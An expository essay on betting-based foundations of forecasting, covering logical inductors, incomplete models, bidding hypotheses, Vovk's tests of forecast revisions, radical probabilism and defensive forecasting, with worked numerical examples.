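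A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is provable, but neither A nor B is. A trader that buys ten shares of A at 0.20 and ten of B at 0.30 spends 5. Once the process publishes "A or B", the shares are worth at least 10 in every remaining case.

### Why the prices settle

Suppose the price of some sentence keeps falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60, forever. A trader can profit by buying a share when the price is low and selling it when the price is high. Its orders must vary continuously with the price, so it starts buying at 0.45 and owns a full share by 0.40, then starts selling at 0.55 and has sold everything by 0.60. Each full cycle earns at least 0.10, so its profit grows without limit. It never owns more than one share, so it can never be more than 0.45 behind. This trader therefore exploits the market. No such trader can exploit a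 logical inductor, so the price of every sentence in a logical inductor must converge.

The limit of one share is needed to keep the trader's possible losses bounded. Without it, a trader could buy 10 shares in the first cycle, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third. It would profit from each batch, but the amount it could lose would keep growing, so it wouldn't count as exploiting the market, for the same reason that Skeptic may not go into debt.

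### Finding prices that no trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can produce such prices for any deductive process. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. List the traders. The algorithm goes through all pairs of a computer program and a time limit. If the program doesn't produce a valid strategy within the limit, that trader places no orders for the day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list, and trader k joins the market on day k.
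2. Cap the losses. Each trader gets copies with loss limits of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The algorithm scales down a copy's orders whenever they could take its losses past its limit.
3. Combine the traders. The copy of trader k with loss limit b gets the weight 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. With these weights, the combined trader can never lose more than 2.
4. Set prices at which the combined trader can't profit.

The last step uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. An adjustment adds to each price the number of shares the combined trader would buy at the current prices, then cuts off the result at 0 and 1. Since the orders vary continuously with the prices, the theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. For example, if the trader orders 0.7 − p shares of a sentence at price p, only the price 0.7 is unchanged, and there the trader orders nothing. If it would buy a share at every price,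 the unchanged price is 1, and a share that costs 1 can't make a profit. In general, at unchanged prices the trader buys only at 1 and sells only at 0. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the combined trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ on day n, and so less than 1 in total.

Therefore, no single trader can exploit the market. If one could, its weighted share of the combined trader's profit would eventually outweigh the other traders' losses of at most 2, and the combined trader would gain more than 1. The argument also gives a ceiling of 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, which trader k's profit never reaches if the trader is never more than b behind. This resembles the Bayesian bound, under which a Skeptic who bets according to a model with prior weight w never has more than 1/w. The ceiling is 768 for trader 3 with a loss limit of 5, but about 7.6 × 10³⁰ for trader 100 with a loss limit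 of 1, which is too high to protect the market in practice.

Without continuous orders, suitable prices might not exist. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 0.50. A trader could then profit at every price by buying below 0.50 and selling at 0.50 or above. If the trader's orders had to change continuously with the price, it would place no order at some price between those where it buys and those where it sells, and the market could use that price. If there is a new sentence of this kind every day, their prices converge to 0.50. Defensive forecasting, a method of making calibrated forecasts, relies on a similar fixed point.

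### What the market learns

In the limit, a logical inductor's prices obey all the rules of probability, and every provable sentence has a price of 1. A much simpler program could get the provable sentences right, though not the rest, by pricing every sentence at 0 and changing the price to 1 when a proof appears. Logical inductors also learn patterns long before the proofs appear.

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each input n, running the program proves that the output is 0, 1 or 2, but this may take far more than n days. If the price of the sentence about input n kept falling below 0.90 on day n, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make a profit of at least 0.10. The price on day n must therefore approach 1 as n grows. Similarly, if the slow weather simulation always predicts rain after a certain pressure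 pattern, the rain program would learn to expect that prediction without running the simulation.

Where there is no usable pattern, the market's prices approach the frequency with which sentences of a given kind are true. For example, if no efficient method can predict the 2ⁿ-th decimal digit of π, the prices of sentences of the form "the 2ⁿ-th decimal digit of π is a 7" approach 0.10.

The market also never becomes certain of a sentence without a proof. Suppose the price of a sentence that the process never refutes fell towards 0. A trader could buy one share at 1/2, another at 1/4, another at 1/8 and so on. It would spend no more than 1 in total, but the value of its shares if the sentence is true would grow without limit. The price must therefore converge to a number above 0. For the same reason, the price of a sentence that has no proof can't converge to 1.

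The criterion does not specify how prices must change from one day to the next, so they need not follow the conditioning rule. This makes logical induction a natural model for radical probabilism, the view that beliefs can change rationally in ways other than conditioning.

### Models that describe part of the world

Traders could also bet on observations, such as the bits of a webcam image. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) adapts the method to forecasting. It addresses a weakness of Bayesian learning, which needs models that give a probability to everything.

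Suppose a sensor sends every rain reading twice, and each day independently has a 50% chance of being wet. Model A includes the repetition but assigns a 99% probability to rain each day. Model B treats every reading as a separate toss of a fair coin. A assigns the two readings a probability of 0.99 on a wet day and 0.01 on a dry day, while B assigns them 0.25 on either. Over one wet and one dry day, the probability B assigns to the readings is about six times A's. A Bayesian with only these two models will therefore come to rely on B, and will keep giving the second reading a 50% chance of differing from the first.

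An *incomplete model* can describe the repetition and leave the weather open. Formally, it is a credal set, meaning a convex set of probability distributions, over infinite sequences of observations, so it contains every mixture of its members. Another of Kosoy's examples is a sensor that, 30% of the time, sends one of its three possible readings at random. The model requires only that each reading always have a probability of at least 0.1.

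Kosoy proves that for any list of incomplete models, even an infinite one, some single forecaster learns all the true ones. If the true distribution belongs to a model on the list, the forecasts converge to that model with probability one, and if it belongs to several, they converge to each of them. The parts of the world that these models don't describe can be arbitrarily complicated and may even respond to the forecasts.

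The proof assigns gamblers to each model. When a forecast lies outside a model's convex set of distributions, the Hahn–Banach theorem from geometry guarantees that some bet has a positive expected gain under every distribution in the set. For example, if the forecast gives one of the three readings a probability of only 0.04, a ticket on that reading costs 0.04 and is worth at least 0.10 on average if the model is true. The gambler uses only bets whose expected gain is at least a fixed fraction of the money at risk, and it waits until its earlier bets are nearly settled before making new ones. If the model is true, the gambler has no chance of losing an infinite amount and is certain to gain without limit if it keeps making sizeable bets.

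A fixed-point theorem then supplies forecasts against which all the gamblers combined make no profit. As in logical induction, a gambler with limited losses can therefore make only a limited profit. So the gamblers assigned to a true model must run out of worthwhile bets, which happens only if the forecasts approach the model.

This convergence is weaker than the merging of opinions that Blackwell and Dubins proved, because Kosoy's measure of distance gives less weight to differences in the remote future, while their theorem covers every future event equally. But Kosoy's theorem requires only a true statement about part of the true distribution, rather than a prior that allows for the complete distribution, as Blackwell and Dubins require. Kosoy's theorem ignores how much computation the forecasts take and describes their behavior only in the limit. Similar sets of distributions are central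 to infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to decide when no complete model is true.

### Hypotheses that bid for decisions

A logical inductor produces probabilities but doesn't choose actions. An agent could choose the action with the highest expected payoff at the market's prices, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) find this unsatisfactory because the prices don't reliably indicate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Their paper, *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, instead has hypotheses compete directly for control of the agent's choices.

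In each round, the agent faces a finite set of options, picks one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The hypotheses compete in an auction, and none may bid more than its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays the reward it promised and collects the reward that results. Suppose a hypothesis with wealth 2 promises 0.9, but its advice brings only 0.5. It loses 0.4 each time it wins, so after three wins it has 0.8 left and can't bid 0.9 again. A hypothesis that promises 0.5 and delivers 0.5 keeps its wealth. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even one that has lost everything can eventually bid again.

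Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent run this way does not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. They also prove that if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent tests its recommendations often enough to show that the predictions are too high. Over these tests, the total shortfall in rewards grows without limit.

These conditions determine what the agent learns in a problem that an agent with perfect logical knowledge cannot solve. One option gives a certain reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's own program chooses the certain 0.5, and nothing otherwise. If an agent knew that it would take the certain 0.5, it would know that the other option was worth 1 and take that instead. If it knew that it would take the other option, it would know that option was worth nothing and take the 0.5. No agent can therefore both know its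 own choice and choose the best option. In the auction, one hypothesis recommends the certain option with a promised reward of 0.5, and the agent always receives that reward when it follows the recommendation. The agent must therefore come to expect at least 0.5, which it can earn only by taking the certain option almost every time.

The theory also covers choices that depend on digits of π. Suppose the agent can take either a fixed sum or the value of a very remote binary digit of π, and can't predict such digits better than chance. It learns to take the digit when the sum is below 0.5 and to take the sum when it is above 0.5. When two such agents play each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, they may learn to cooperate. They may also settle on many other patterns, so the theory doesn't predict which one they will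 reach.

### Wealth as a track record

In the auction, a hypothesis's wealth records how well its promises have held up. One can similarly read a trader's wealth as the track record of a theory. On this reading, traders resemble scientific theories more than Bayesian hypotheses do. A Bayesian hypothesis must give a probability to every observation, and only one hypothesis can be true. A trader can bet on only one subject, and many traders can succeed together. Some traders can profit without any view of the world. If the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to 0.90, a trader can buy both and make 0.10 without knowing what the sentence means.

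Traders also earn money only from bets they make in advance, which creates a difficulty with old evidence. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit departed from Newton's predictions, and when Einstein's theory explained the discrepancy, physicists counted this strongly in its favour. But a trader that joins the market today earns nothing for explaining what everyone already knows. Garrabrant and colleagues claim to solve this only weakly, in that the market gets better over time at finding patterns in old data. The market gets its new theories from a brute-force list of all efficient programs.

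Wealth is also an imperfect measure of truth. A trader that correctly gives rain a 30% chance makes no money when the market price is already 0.30. If a trader with 8 units divides them among eight nearly identical copies, each copy has 1 unit but is as accurate as the original. In logical induction, a trader's influence also depends partly on its place in the list of traders, which the designer can choose freely. Large profits therefore show that a trader has found errors in the prices, but not that its theory is true.

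### How the traders differ from Skeptic

The three theories share Shafer and Vovk's idea that a forecaster fails if someone with limited losses can win without limit. A trader whose net losses never exceed b units corresponds to a Skeptic who starts with b units and never goes into debt. But the theories differ in who bets, on what, and with how much computing power.

| Theory | Who bets | On what | Computing power of the bettors |
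|---|---|---|---|
| Shafer and Vovk | Skeptic, an opponent of the forecaster | Outcomes that Reality announces | No limit |
| Garrabrant and colleagues | All efficient traders | Sentences of logic | Time limited to a power of n on day n |
| Kosoy | Gamblers assigned to each incomplete model | The whole future sequence of observations | No limit |
| Oesterheld and colleagues | Hypotheses on a chosen list | Rewards from their own advice | Less than the agent's |

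Skeptic also has the advantage of seeing the forecast before he bets. The internal traders must submit their strategies first, and the market then sets prices in response, so a forecaster can be sure of defeating these traders.

The limit on traders' computing power makes the standard achievable, but an agent that no efficient trader can exploit may still lose steadily to an opponent with more computing power. Suppose a logical inductor prices "this digit is a 7" at 0.10 for a series of remote digits. A Skeptic with a faster computer can work out the digits, buy only the winning shares and make 0.90 on each.

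### Time, cost and unsettled bets

The most serious objection is that the guarantees don't include a time by which the agent's beliefs will be good. For logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate such a time in general. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence, a day after which the sentence's price would be within a chosen distance of 1 if the sentence had a proof. One could then search for a proof and, at the same time, for a price that was still too low after that day. One search would always succeed, because the price of a sentence without a proof converges to less than 1. The two searches would therefore determine whether any given sentence has a proof, which no program can do for theories that include basic arithmetic.

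Slow proofs lengthen the delay. Suppose the proofs of a series of sentences arrive on days 1, 10, 100 and so on, and a trader waits for each proof before buying again. It buys the second sentence on day 2 and collects on day 10. If it then buys the tenth sentence, it has to wait until day 1,000,000,000 to collect. Garrabrant and colleagues note that cleverer traders would be faster, but they give no schedule.

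The auction has a similar problem. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example allowance, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. After a thousand rounds, hypothesis 100 has received 0.00075 in total. It would need more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ rounds before it could bid 0.5 from its allowance alone. A designer can put promising hypotheses first or choose a different allowance, but either choice relies on prior judgement, much as a Bayesian prior does.

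The logical induction algorithm also requires a prohibitive amount of computation. To set its prices, it tries one list of fractions after another and checks each against every assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences involved. Forty sentences have about a trillion assignments. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and give no running time, because that depends on the order in which it lists traders and fractions. The algorithm also can't concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision. The researchers compare it with an ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. No computer can run that predictor, but practical methods that combine many models share its basic design. In 2016 the researchers left open whether a small market of fast traders would work well in practice.

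The auction needs less computation. To cover all hypotheses that run within a given time, the agent needs only that time multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. But Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, the agent can't cover them all within the same time limit, so it can never test every strategy as complex as itself.

A final objection concerns sentences that are never proved or refuted. In Shafer and Vovk's game, Reality settles each bet and Skeptic has the money. In a logical inductor, a trader can count as infinitely rich because of shares in such a sentence. The trader that buys at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on may never collect anything, so a critic can ask why an agent should fear losses it will never pay. The objection is weaker against the trader that bought both A and B, because its profit is the same whichever is true. For a single undecidable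 sentence, the better defence is that the agent may later want to accept the sentence as an axiom, and it could not condition on anything to which it had given probability zero.

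## Must an agent update its beliefs by conditioning?

A logical inductor can change its prices without conditioning. An agent that forecasts ordinary events may also have good reason not to condition, because conditioning works only if the agent's prior covers everything the agent might learn. Vovk (2024), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, argues that such a prior is unrealistic for problems like weather forecasting, and that coherence doesn't require conditioning anyway. He proposes testing changes of belief by betting on them.

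### The principle of total evidence

Conditioning relies on the *principle of total evidence*, which requires that the agent has learned nothing beyond the observation it conditions on. In the two-day example, conditioning on a wet first day gives a 2/3 chance of rain on the second. If satellite pictures also arrive overnight showing clear skies for hundreds of kilometres, a sensible program will forecast much less than 2/3, say 10%. It can't calculate this new forecast from its four original probabilities, because they cover only wet and dry days.

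A Bayesian would answer that the program should have had a prior for the pictures too. That prior would have to cover every combination of pictures and weather before the first picture arrived. Vovk considers this hopeless for a forecaster such as the UK Met Office, which receives data from weather stations around the globe and from space. The statistician Michael Goldstein made the same point in 1983 about a doctor examining a patient. Even for rain alone, thirty days have more than a billion possible sequences of wet and dry, and the program needs a probability for each unless it derives them from a simpler model.

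An agent can also change its forecasts without receiving any data. For example, its slow weather simulation may finish at midnight and predict rain, a result already implied by the code and inputs. The philosopher Ian Hacking objected in 1967 that conditioning ignores the time and effort that thinking takes. Even Lewis, who devised the Dutch book for conditioning, accepted that people should sometimes revise their beliefs after a conceptual discovery.

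### Coherence permits any sequence of forecasts

Vovk proves that coherence over time places no restriction on the forecasts an agent actually issues. Suppose an agent issues a finite sequence of forecasts, none of which assigns probability zero to a possible future. Then, whatever the outcomes, there is a larger probability space in which an agent that updates by conditioning has a positive chance of issuing exactly those forecasts and seeing those outcomes.

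The proof adds hidden signals. In the satellite example, the program forecasts 10% instead of 2/3 after a wet first day. The table splits the original probabilities by whether a hidden signal occurs.

| Weather | Signal | No signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, then wet | 0.003 | 0.197 | 0.2 |
| Wet, then dry | 0.027 | 0.073 | 0.1 |
| Chance of second-day rain after a wet first day | 10% | 73% | 67% |

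The totals match the program's original probabilities, and an agent that saw the signal and conditioned on it would forecast 10%. A rare enough signal can justify any other forecast in the same way. For longer periods, the proof adds a new signal each day.

Nobody can therefore prove the program incoherent from its forecasts alone. Suppose Skeptic had a strategy that could never lose money and that made money on this particular run. In the larger space, every bet at the program's prices is fair, so his expected gain is zero. But a strategy that never loses and sometimes wins has a positive expected gain, so no such strategy exists. Lewis's opponent could guarantee himself a profit only because he knew the program's next forecast in advance.

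### Betting on changes of forecast

Since coherence is too weak, Vovk asks for *agreement with reality*. A forecaster lacks it if an opponent who can lose only a tiny amount makes a substantial gain. To test for it, Vovk lets Skeptic bet on the whole future and change his bets as the forecasts change. Each day of the game has four steps:

1. Forecaster announces a probability for every possible sequence of weather over the remaining days. Each probability is the price of a ticket that pays 1 at the end if that sequence occurs.
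2. Skeptic sells the tickets he bought the day before at the new prices.
3. Skeptic buys a new set of tickets at the same prices. He may also sell tickets he doesn't own.
4. Reality announces the day's weather, which makes some tickets worthless.

After the last day, the ticket for the sequence that occurred pays 1. As before, Skeptic starts with 1 unit and may not go into debt.

If Skeptic holds s tickets and their price moves from q to q′, his capital changes by s(q′ − q). A ticket on two wet days costs 0.2 at first. If the first day is wet and the program then forecasts 50% for the second, the price rises to 0.5 and Skeptic gains 0.3 per ticket. Vovk splits such a gain into the part conditioning would have produced and the part due to the program's departure from conditioning. Here, conditioning would have raised the price to 2/3, for a gain of 0.467, and the departure reduced that gain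 by 0.167. If the program always conditions, the departure is always zero and Skeptic needs only ordinary bets on the next day's weather. Otherwise, he can also bet on the departures.

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if it rains on the day the building opens, several months away, and the program's price for it keeps swinging between 0.4 and 0.6. Skeptic can buy low and sell high like the trader in a logical inductor's market, but he reinvests all his capital, so each cycle multiplies it by 1.5. Starting with 1 unit and never risking more than that, he has 17.1 units after seven cycles and 25.6 after eight. If he also buys tickets on dry weather, which cost 0.4 when the rain tickets cost 0.6, he profits from the falls too and passes 20 units in four cycles. These profits don't depend on the weather on opening day, so Skeptic can discredit a long-range forecast before anyone knows the outcome.

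Hidden signals could still explain the swings, but that explanation would be improbable. If each price is a conditional probability, a ticket bought at 0.4 has at most a 2/3 chance of ever reaching 0.6, because otherwise buying it would have a positive expected gain. The chance of eight such rises is therefore at most (2/3)⁸, or 3.9%. Ville's inequality gives the same limit for a capital of 25.6. A single swing proves little, since good evidence might have arrived and later turned out to be misleading.

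A Bayesian who thinks the forecasts come from conditioning on hidden information can't dismiss these bets as unfair. Vovk proves that, for finite probability spaces, the capital records Skeptic can achieve are exactly the test martingales that depend only on forecasts and outcomes and are valid whichever larger probability space the forecasts and outcomes come from.

Assigning a probability to every sequence over a long period is impractical, so Vovk also describes a version in which the program forecasts only a fixed number of days ahead. A week has 128 possible sequences of wet and dry days, so the program has to specify 127 probabilities, and the last follows from the rest. Weather apps publish only each day's chance of rain, without the probabilities of combinations.

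### Radical probabilism

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had earlier rejected the idea that learning always means becoming certain of something. In a dimly lit room, a person may become more confident that a chair is green without being sure of any observation that would justify it. Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. Suppose a faulty sensor leaves the program 80% sure that the first day was wet. The forecast for the second day is then an average of the forecasts that conditioning would give after a wet day and after a dry one:

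0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/7 = 0.56.

Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which the program is 100% sure.

Jeffrey's rule can give different results when the same reports arrive in a different order. Suppose the program starts from its original four probabilities and receives an unclear report about each day, which sets that day's probability of rain to 60%. The program ends with a 67% probability that the first day was wet if it handles the first-day report first, and 60% if it handles that report last. The computer scientist Judea Pearl preferred to have each source report a likelihood ratio. The program multiplies these ratios, so the order doesn't matter.

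Jeffrey's rule still keeps conditional probabilities fixed, so in the example the chance of second-day rain given a wet first day remains 2/3. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that conditional probabilities should sometimes change too, because someone may learn that a statement is true and also change their mind about what makes it true. For example, a program may learn that its rain gauge is wet and also come to suspect that a garden sprinkler wet it. Jeffrey's *radical probabilism* allows such changes and doesn't require the agent to follow any fixed formula.

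The framework still limits how an agent can change its forecasts. An agent's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make tomorrow. If it sells a ticket for 0.50 today while expecting to price it at 0.60 tomorrow, it expects to lose money to anyone who buys the ticket and sells it back. Its forecasts should also eventually settle, since Skeptic can profit from endless swings.

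A program that conditions perfectly can still break the second requirement. Suppose it gives equal weight to two models, one with rain on 1/3 of days and the other with rain on 2/3, but each day has a 50% chance of rain. Each wet day doubles the odds in favour of the wetter model, and each dry day halves them. That model's weight is 2/3 whenever wet days are one ahead and 1/3 whenever dry days are one ahead. In an endless series the lead is certain to keep changing, so the weight never settles. The program prices a ticket that pays 1 if most days in some distant summer are wet at almost exactly this weight. Skeptic can buy the ticket at 1/3 and sell it at 2/3. If he starts with 1 unit and reinvests everything, he has 32 units after five such trades.

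Uncertain observations give an artificial agent less reason to abandon conditioning than they give a person. An agent with a rain sensor, for example, can treat the sensor's reading as certain and use a model of the sensor to infer whether it rained. Unfinished calculations are a stronger reason, because the agent can't foresee their results and may need to revise its forecasts when it gets them, even without new data.

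Vovk's main game assumes that Reality announces each outcome with certainty. He also sketches a version for radical probabilists in which Forecaster can keep changing the prices forever and no ticket ever has to pay out. He compares these tickets to company shares. He leaves open under what conditions his results extend to this version.

### Conditioning in a hidden space

Bayesians can reply that an agent which seems to break the rule is conditioning in a larger space that nobody has written down. In 1984 the philosopher Brian Skyrms described an automaton whose engineer sees its probabilities change for no stated reason, while the machine is conditioning on propositions in its own low-level language. Lewis thought his own advice applied to a "superhuman subject" who never mistakes the evidence, and Jeffrey's to fallible people.

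Huttegger (2024) proves in *Superconditioning* exactly when this reply is available. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell showed in 1982 that, with finitely many possibilities, conditioning in a larger space can produce any single change of belief unless the change gives positive probability to something that had probability zero. Huttegger considers all the forecasts an agent might move to next, and shows that they can come from conditioning in a larger space if and only if today's forecast is a weighted average of them, with the same weights for every event.

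Suppose the program prices a ticket at 0.6 today and will price it at either 0.5 or 0.9 tomorrow. Weighting these prices by 3/4 and 1/4 gives an average of 0.6, so a hidden signal with probability 1/4 could explain a rise to 0.9. If tomorrow's price will instead be either 0.7 or 0.9, no weighted average of the two equals 0.6. Skeptic can then buy the ticket today, sell it tomorrow, and be certain to make at least 0.1, provided he knows the two possible prices.

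The reply is mathematically correct but of little use to a designer. In Huttegger's proof, the hidden signals are just labels for the new forecasts, so a program can't use them to work out what to forecast. For a program that is still calculating, the larger space would also have to include logical impossibilities, such as the simulation printing a result that its code and inputs rule out. Such a space also doesn't provide the Bayesian guarantee on log loss, which compares the agent with models it gave weight to in advance.

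Designers can, however, use the averaging condition by running the program on a sample of the inputs it might receive tonight and checking whether tomorrow's forecasts average to today's. This requires some idea of which inputs are likely, but not a full prior. Huttegger regards a violation as a sign, at least to a first approximation, that the agent isn't responding to evidence. The condition doesn't apply when an agent expects to forget or to receive false information. For example, a program that expects someone to tamper with its sensor tonight shouldn't match today's forecast to the one it expects to make tomorrow.

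The Bayesian case for conditioning is stronger when engineers can list the possible inputs, as in a series of coin tosses. Conditioning then determines the agent's forecasts exactly, whereas radical probabilism only restricts them.

### Evidence from language models

Language models are not programmed to condition, but researchers have begun to check whether they satisfy the averaging condition. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used a separate model to rate, from 0 to 1, the belief expressed at each step of a model's reasoning, then tested whether the current belief predicted the next change. In 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, higher beliefs tended to rise relative to lower ones. On forecasting questions the average score was 0.037, so if one belief was 0.25 higher than another, the gap grew by about 0.01 per step. Skeptic would need many questions to profit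 from an effect this small. Forecasts were also less accurate in set-ups where belief changes were more predictable. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4, and a rating of written reasoning is only a rough substitute for a price.

Engineers can also train a model to meet the condition without writing down a prior. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in its context. The model received no new information, so its average probabilities should have stayed the same, but they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. Fine-tuning with a penalty for inconsistency reduced the drift without lowering accuracy. Stable averages are necessary for the condition but don't prove that the model meets it.

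To test an agent's changes of forecast by resale, we need a record of its successive forecasts on the same questions. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) includes such records for 408 questions from three collections. The forecasts generally became more accurate as the agents did more research, but accuracy can improve even if the changes are partly predictable. Skeptic's trades can test revisions without a human standard, but *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compares models' revisions with those of human forecasters, on the grounds that the final outcome doesn't show what was reasonable to believe earlier.

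A direct comparison would give two agents the same questions, data and computing power. One would start from an explicit prior and condition on its recorded data, while the other would revise its forecasts freely. Skeptic would fix his trading strategies in advance and bet against both until the questions were resolved. The comparison would also need to include log loss, because Skeptic could not profit from resale against an agent that never changed its forecasts, however little it knew. If the free agent had the lower log loss and Skeptic made no more money against it, designers would have no practical reason to insist on conditioning. If Skeptic kept making large gains from the free agent's revisions but not from the conditioning agent's, designers would have reason to require conditioning, or at least to penalise predictable changes. The answer may differ between coin tosses and weather,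 so the comparison should include both.

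## Can calibration be guaranteed without a true model?

An agent that doesn't condition needs another way to choose its forecasts, and it could try to choose ones that will be calibrated whatever happens. Dawid's 1982 theorem guarantees a Bayesian's calibration only under the Bayesian's own prior. A guarantee that needs no true model has to hold for every sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent.

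### No fixed rule is calibrated on every sequence

If drivers avoid a road when the published probability of a traffic jam is at least 0.5, and otherwise crowd onto it and cause a jam, every forecast is wrong by at least 0.5. All forecasts below 0.5 are too low and all others are too high, so the errors within each group don't cancel out. Over 10,000 days, the sizes of the errors add up to at least 5,000.

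Dawid published this construction in 1985, in a comment on Oakes's proof that no self-calibrating prior exists. It defeats every forecaster that follows a fixed rule, because Reality can run the same rule to work out the forecast in advance.

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that Forecaster can be calibrated in the long run against any opponent by drawing each forecast at random, provided that the opponent must act before seeing the draw. In the traffic example, the program could toss a coin each evening to choose between forecasting a 49% and a 51% chance of a jam. Drivers who don't know the result can't react to it. If the road jams on half of all days, it therefore jams on about half of the days with each forecast, and each forecast is off by only about a percentage point. If the drivers' habits change, the program has to change its pair of numbers, and Foster and Vohra showed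 that it can always do this well enough to be calibrated in the long run.

The other way around Dawid's construction is to change the test. The construction needs an observer who treats 49.99% and 50% as completely different forecasts. If the observer's test varies continuously with the forecast, Vovk and colleagues show that Forecaster can pass it without randomising. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, connects the two approaches. He starts with a Skeptic who draws sharp distinctions between nearby forecasts, then smooths Skeptic's stakes until they are continuous, which yields the randomised method. For yes-or-no outcomes, Forecaster never has to choose at random among more than two forecasts.

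### Defensive forecasting

Vovk and colleagues call their method *defensive forecasting*. It changes the order of moves in the betting game, so that Skeptic commits himself first, like the internal traders of a logical inductor. Each day has four steps:

1. Skeptic announces a continuous function S, where S(p) is the number of tickets he will buy if the forecast is p. A negative number means that he sells.
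2. Forecaster announces p.
3. Reality announces y, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry.
4. Skeptic gains S(p)(y − p).

Forecaster now knows what stake each possible forecast would provoke, and chooses as follows:

- If S(p) = 0 for some p, announce that p.
- If S is positive everywhere, announce 1.
- If S is negative everywhere, announce 0.

The list covers every case, because a continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero. Where S(p) = 0, Skeptic makes no bet. If the forecast is 1, he buys tickets at a price of 1, which never pay more than 1. If it is 0, he gives tickets away and has to pay out if it rains. His capital therefore never rises, even if Reality sees the forecast before choosing the weather.

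Such forecasts approach 50% on the road with the reactive drivers. They are still slightly too low before every jam and slightly too high before every clear day, but nobody who reads them to a limited number of decimals can detect the pattern.

The theorem extends beyond yes-or-no events. *Predictions as statements and decisions* credits Akimichi Takemura with a 2004 version for any compact set of outcomes, such as temperatures within a fixed range. It also describes a forerunner of the theorem, a lemma by Levin that turns any test of randomness into forecasts that are ideal by that test.

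### From Skeptic's bets to calibrated forecasts

Defensive forecasts are only as good as the bets they defend against. Suppose Skeptic buys a fixed number of tickets if there have been more rainy days so far than the sum of the forecasts, and sells that number if there have been fewer. His stake doesn't depend on the day's forecast p, so Forecaster always announces 0 or 1. Perdomo and Recht (2025) point out in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* that this can amount to forecasting 100% after a wet day and 0% after a dry one. After 10,000 days the average forecast is within 0.0001 of the frequency of rain, but the forecasts are useless as probabilities.

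A better Skeptic looks for errors at each level of forecast. He uses a *kernel*, a function K(p, q) that measures how similar two forecasts are, and stakes

Sₙ(p) = K(p, p₁)(y₁ − p₁) + … + K(p, pₙ₋₁)(yₙ₋₁ − pₙ₋₁).

If it has rained more often than forecast on days with forecasts near p, Sₙ(p) tends to be positive and Skeptic buys. Forecaster looks for the p at which past errors on similar forecasts balance. Vovk and colleagues derive the stake Sₙ(p) from the law of large numbers by giving Skeptic a buying account and a selling account for each forecast level and letting the stakes shrink towards zero.

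The kernel K(p, q) = 1 − |p − q| is simple enough to use by hand. On the first day there are no past errors, so any forecast will do, and Forecaster announces 0.5.

| Day | S(0) | S(1) | Forecast | Weather | Error, y − p | Skeptic's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Wet | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | Dry | −1.00 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.50 | Wet | 0.50 | 0 |
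| 4 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.75 | Wet | 0.25 | 0 |

On day 2, S(p) = 0.5(1 − |p − 0.5|), which is positive everywhere, so the forecast is 1. On day 3, the error from day 2 contributes −p, and the sum is zero at 0.5, so the forecast is 0.5. On day 4, S(p) = (1 − |p − 0.5|) − p. Above 0.5 this equals 1.5 − 2p, which is zero at 0.75, so the forecast is 0.75. The method's guarantee concerns the long run, so it doesn't prevent rash early forecasts such as 100% after a single wet day.

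To prove the guarantee, write the kernel as a sum of products, K(p, q) = f₁(p)f₁(q) + f₂(p)f₂(q) + …, which is possible for every kernel of the kind used here. For each function fⱼ, add up the past errors with weights fⱼ(pᵢ), and let Q be the sum of the squares of these totals. On day n, Q changes by

2Sₙ(pₙ)(yₙ − pₙ) + K(pₙ, pₙ)(yₙ − pₙ)².

The first term is twice Skeptic's gain, which is never positive. The second is at most 1 for this kernel, because K(p, p) = 1. So Q is at most T after T days. In the example, the squared errors add up to 1.5625 and Skeptic has lost 0.25, so Q is 1.0625.

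A small Q limits any weighted total of the errors whose weights are a combination c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … of these functions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total is at most √(c₁² + c₂² + …) × √T. If every error has weight 1, the limit is √(2T), so after 10,000 days the average forecast is within 1.4 percentage points of the frequency of rain. Forecasts near 30% can be checked with a weight that is 1 at 30% and falls steadily to 0 at 20% and 40%, which gives a limit of √(10T), or 316 after 10,000 days. If the program forecasts exactly 30% on half of the days and nothing else between 20% and 40%, it must rain on between 24% and 36% of those days. After a million days, the range narrows to between 29.4% and 30.6%.

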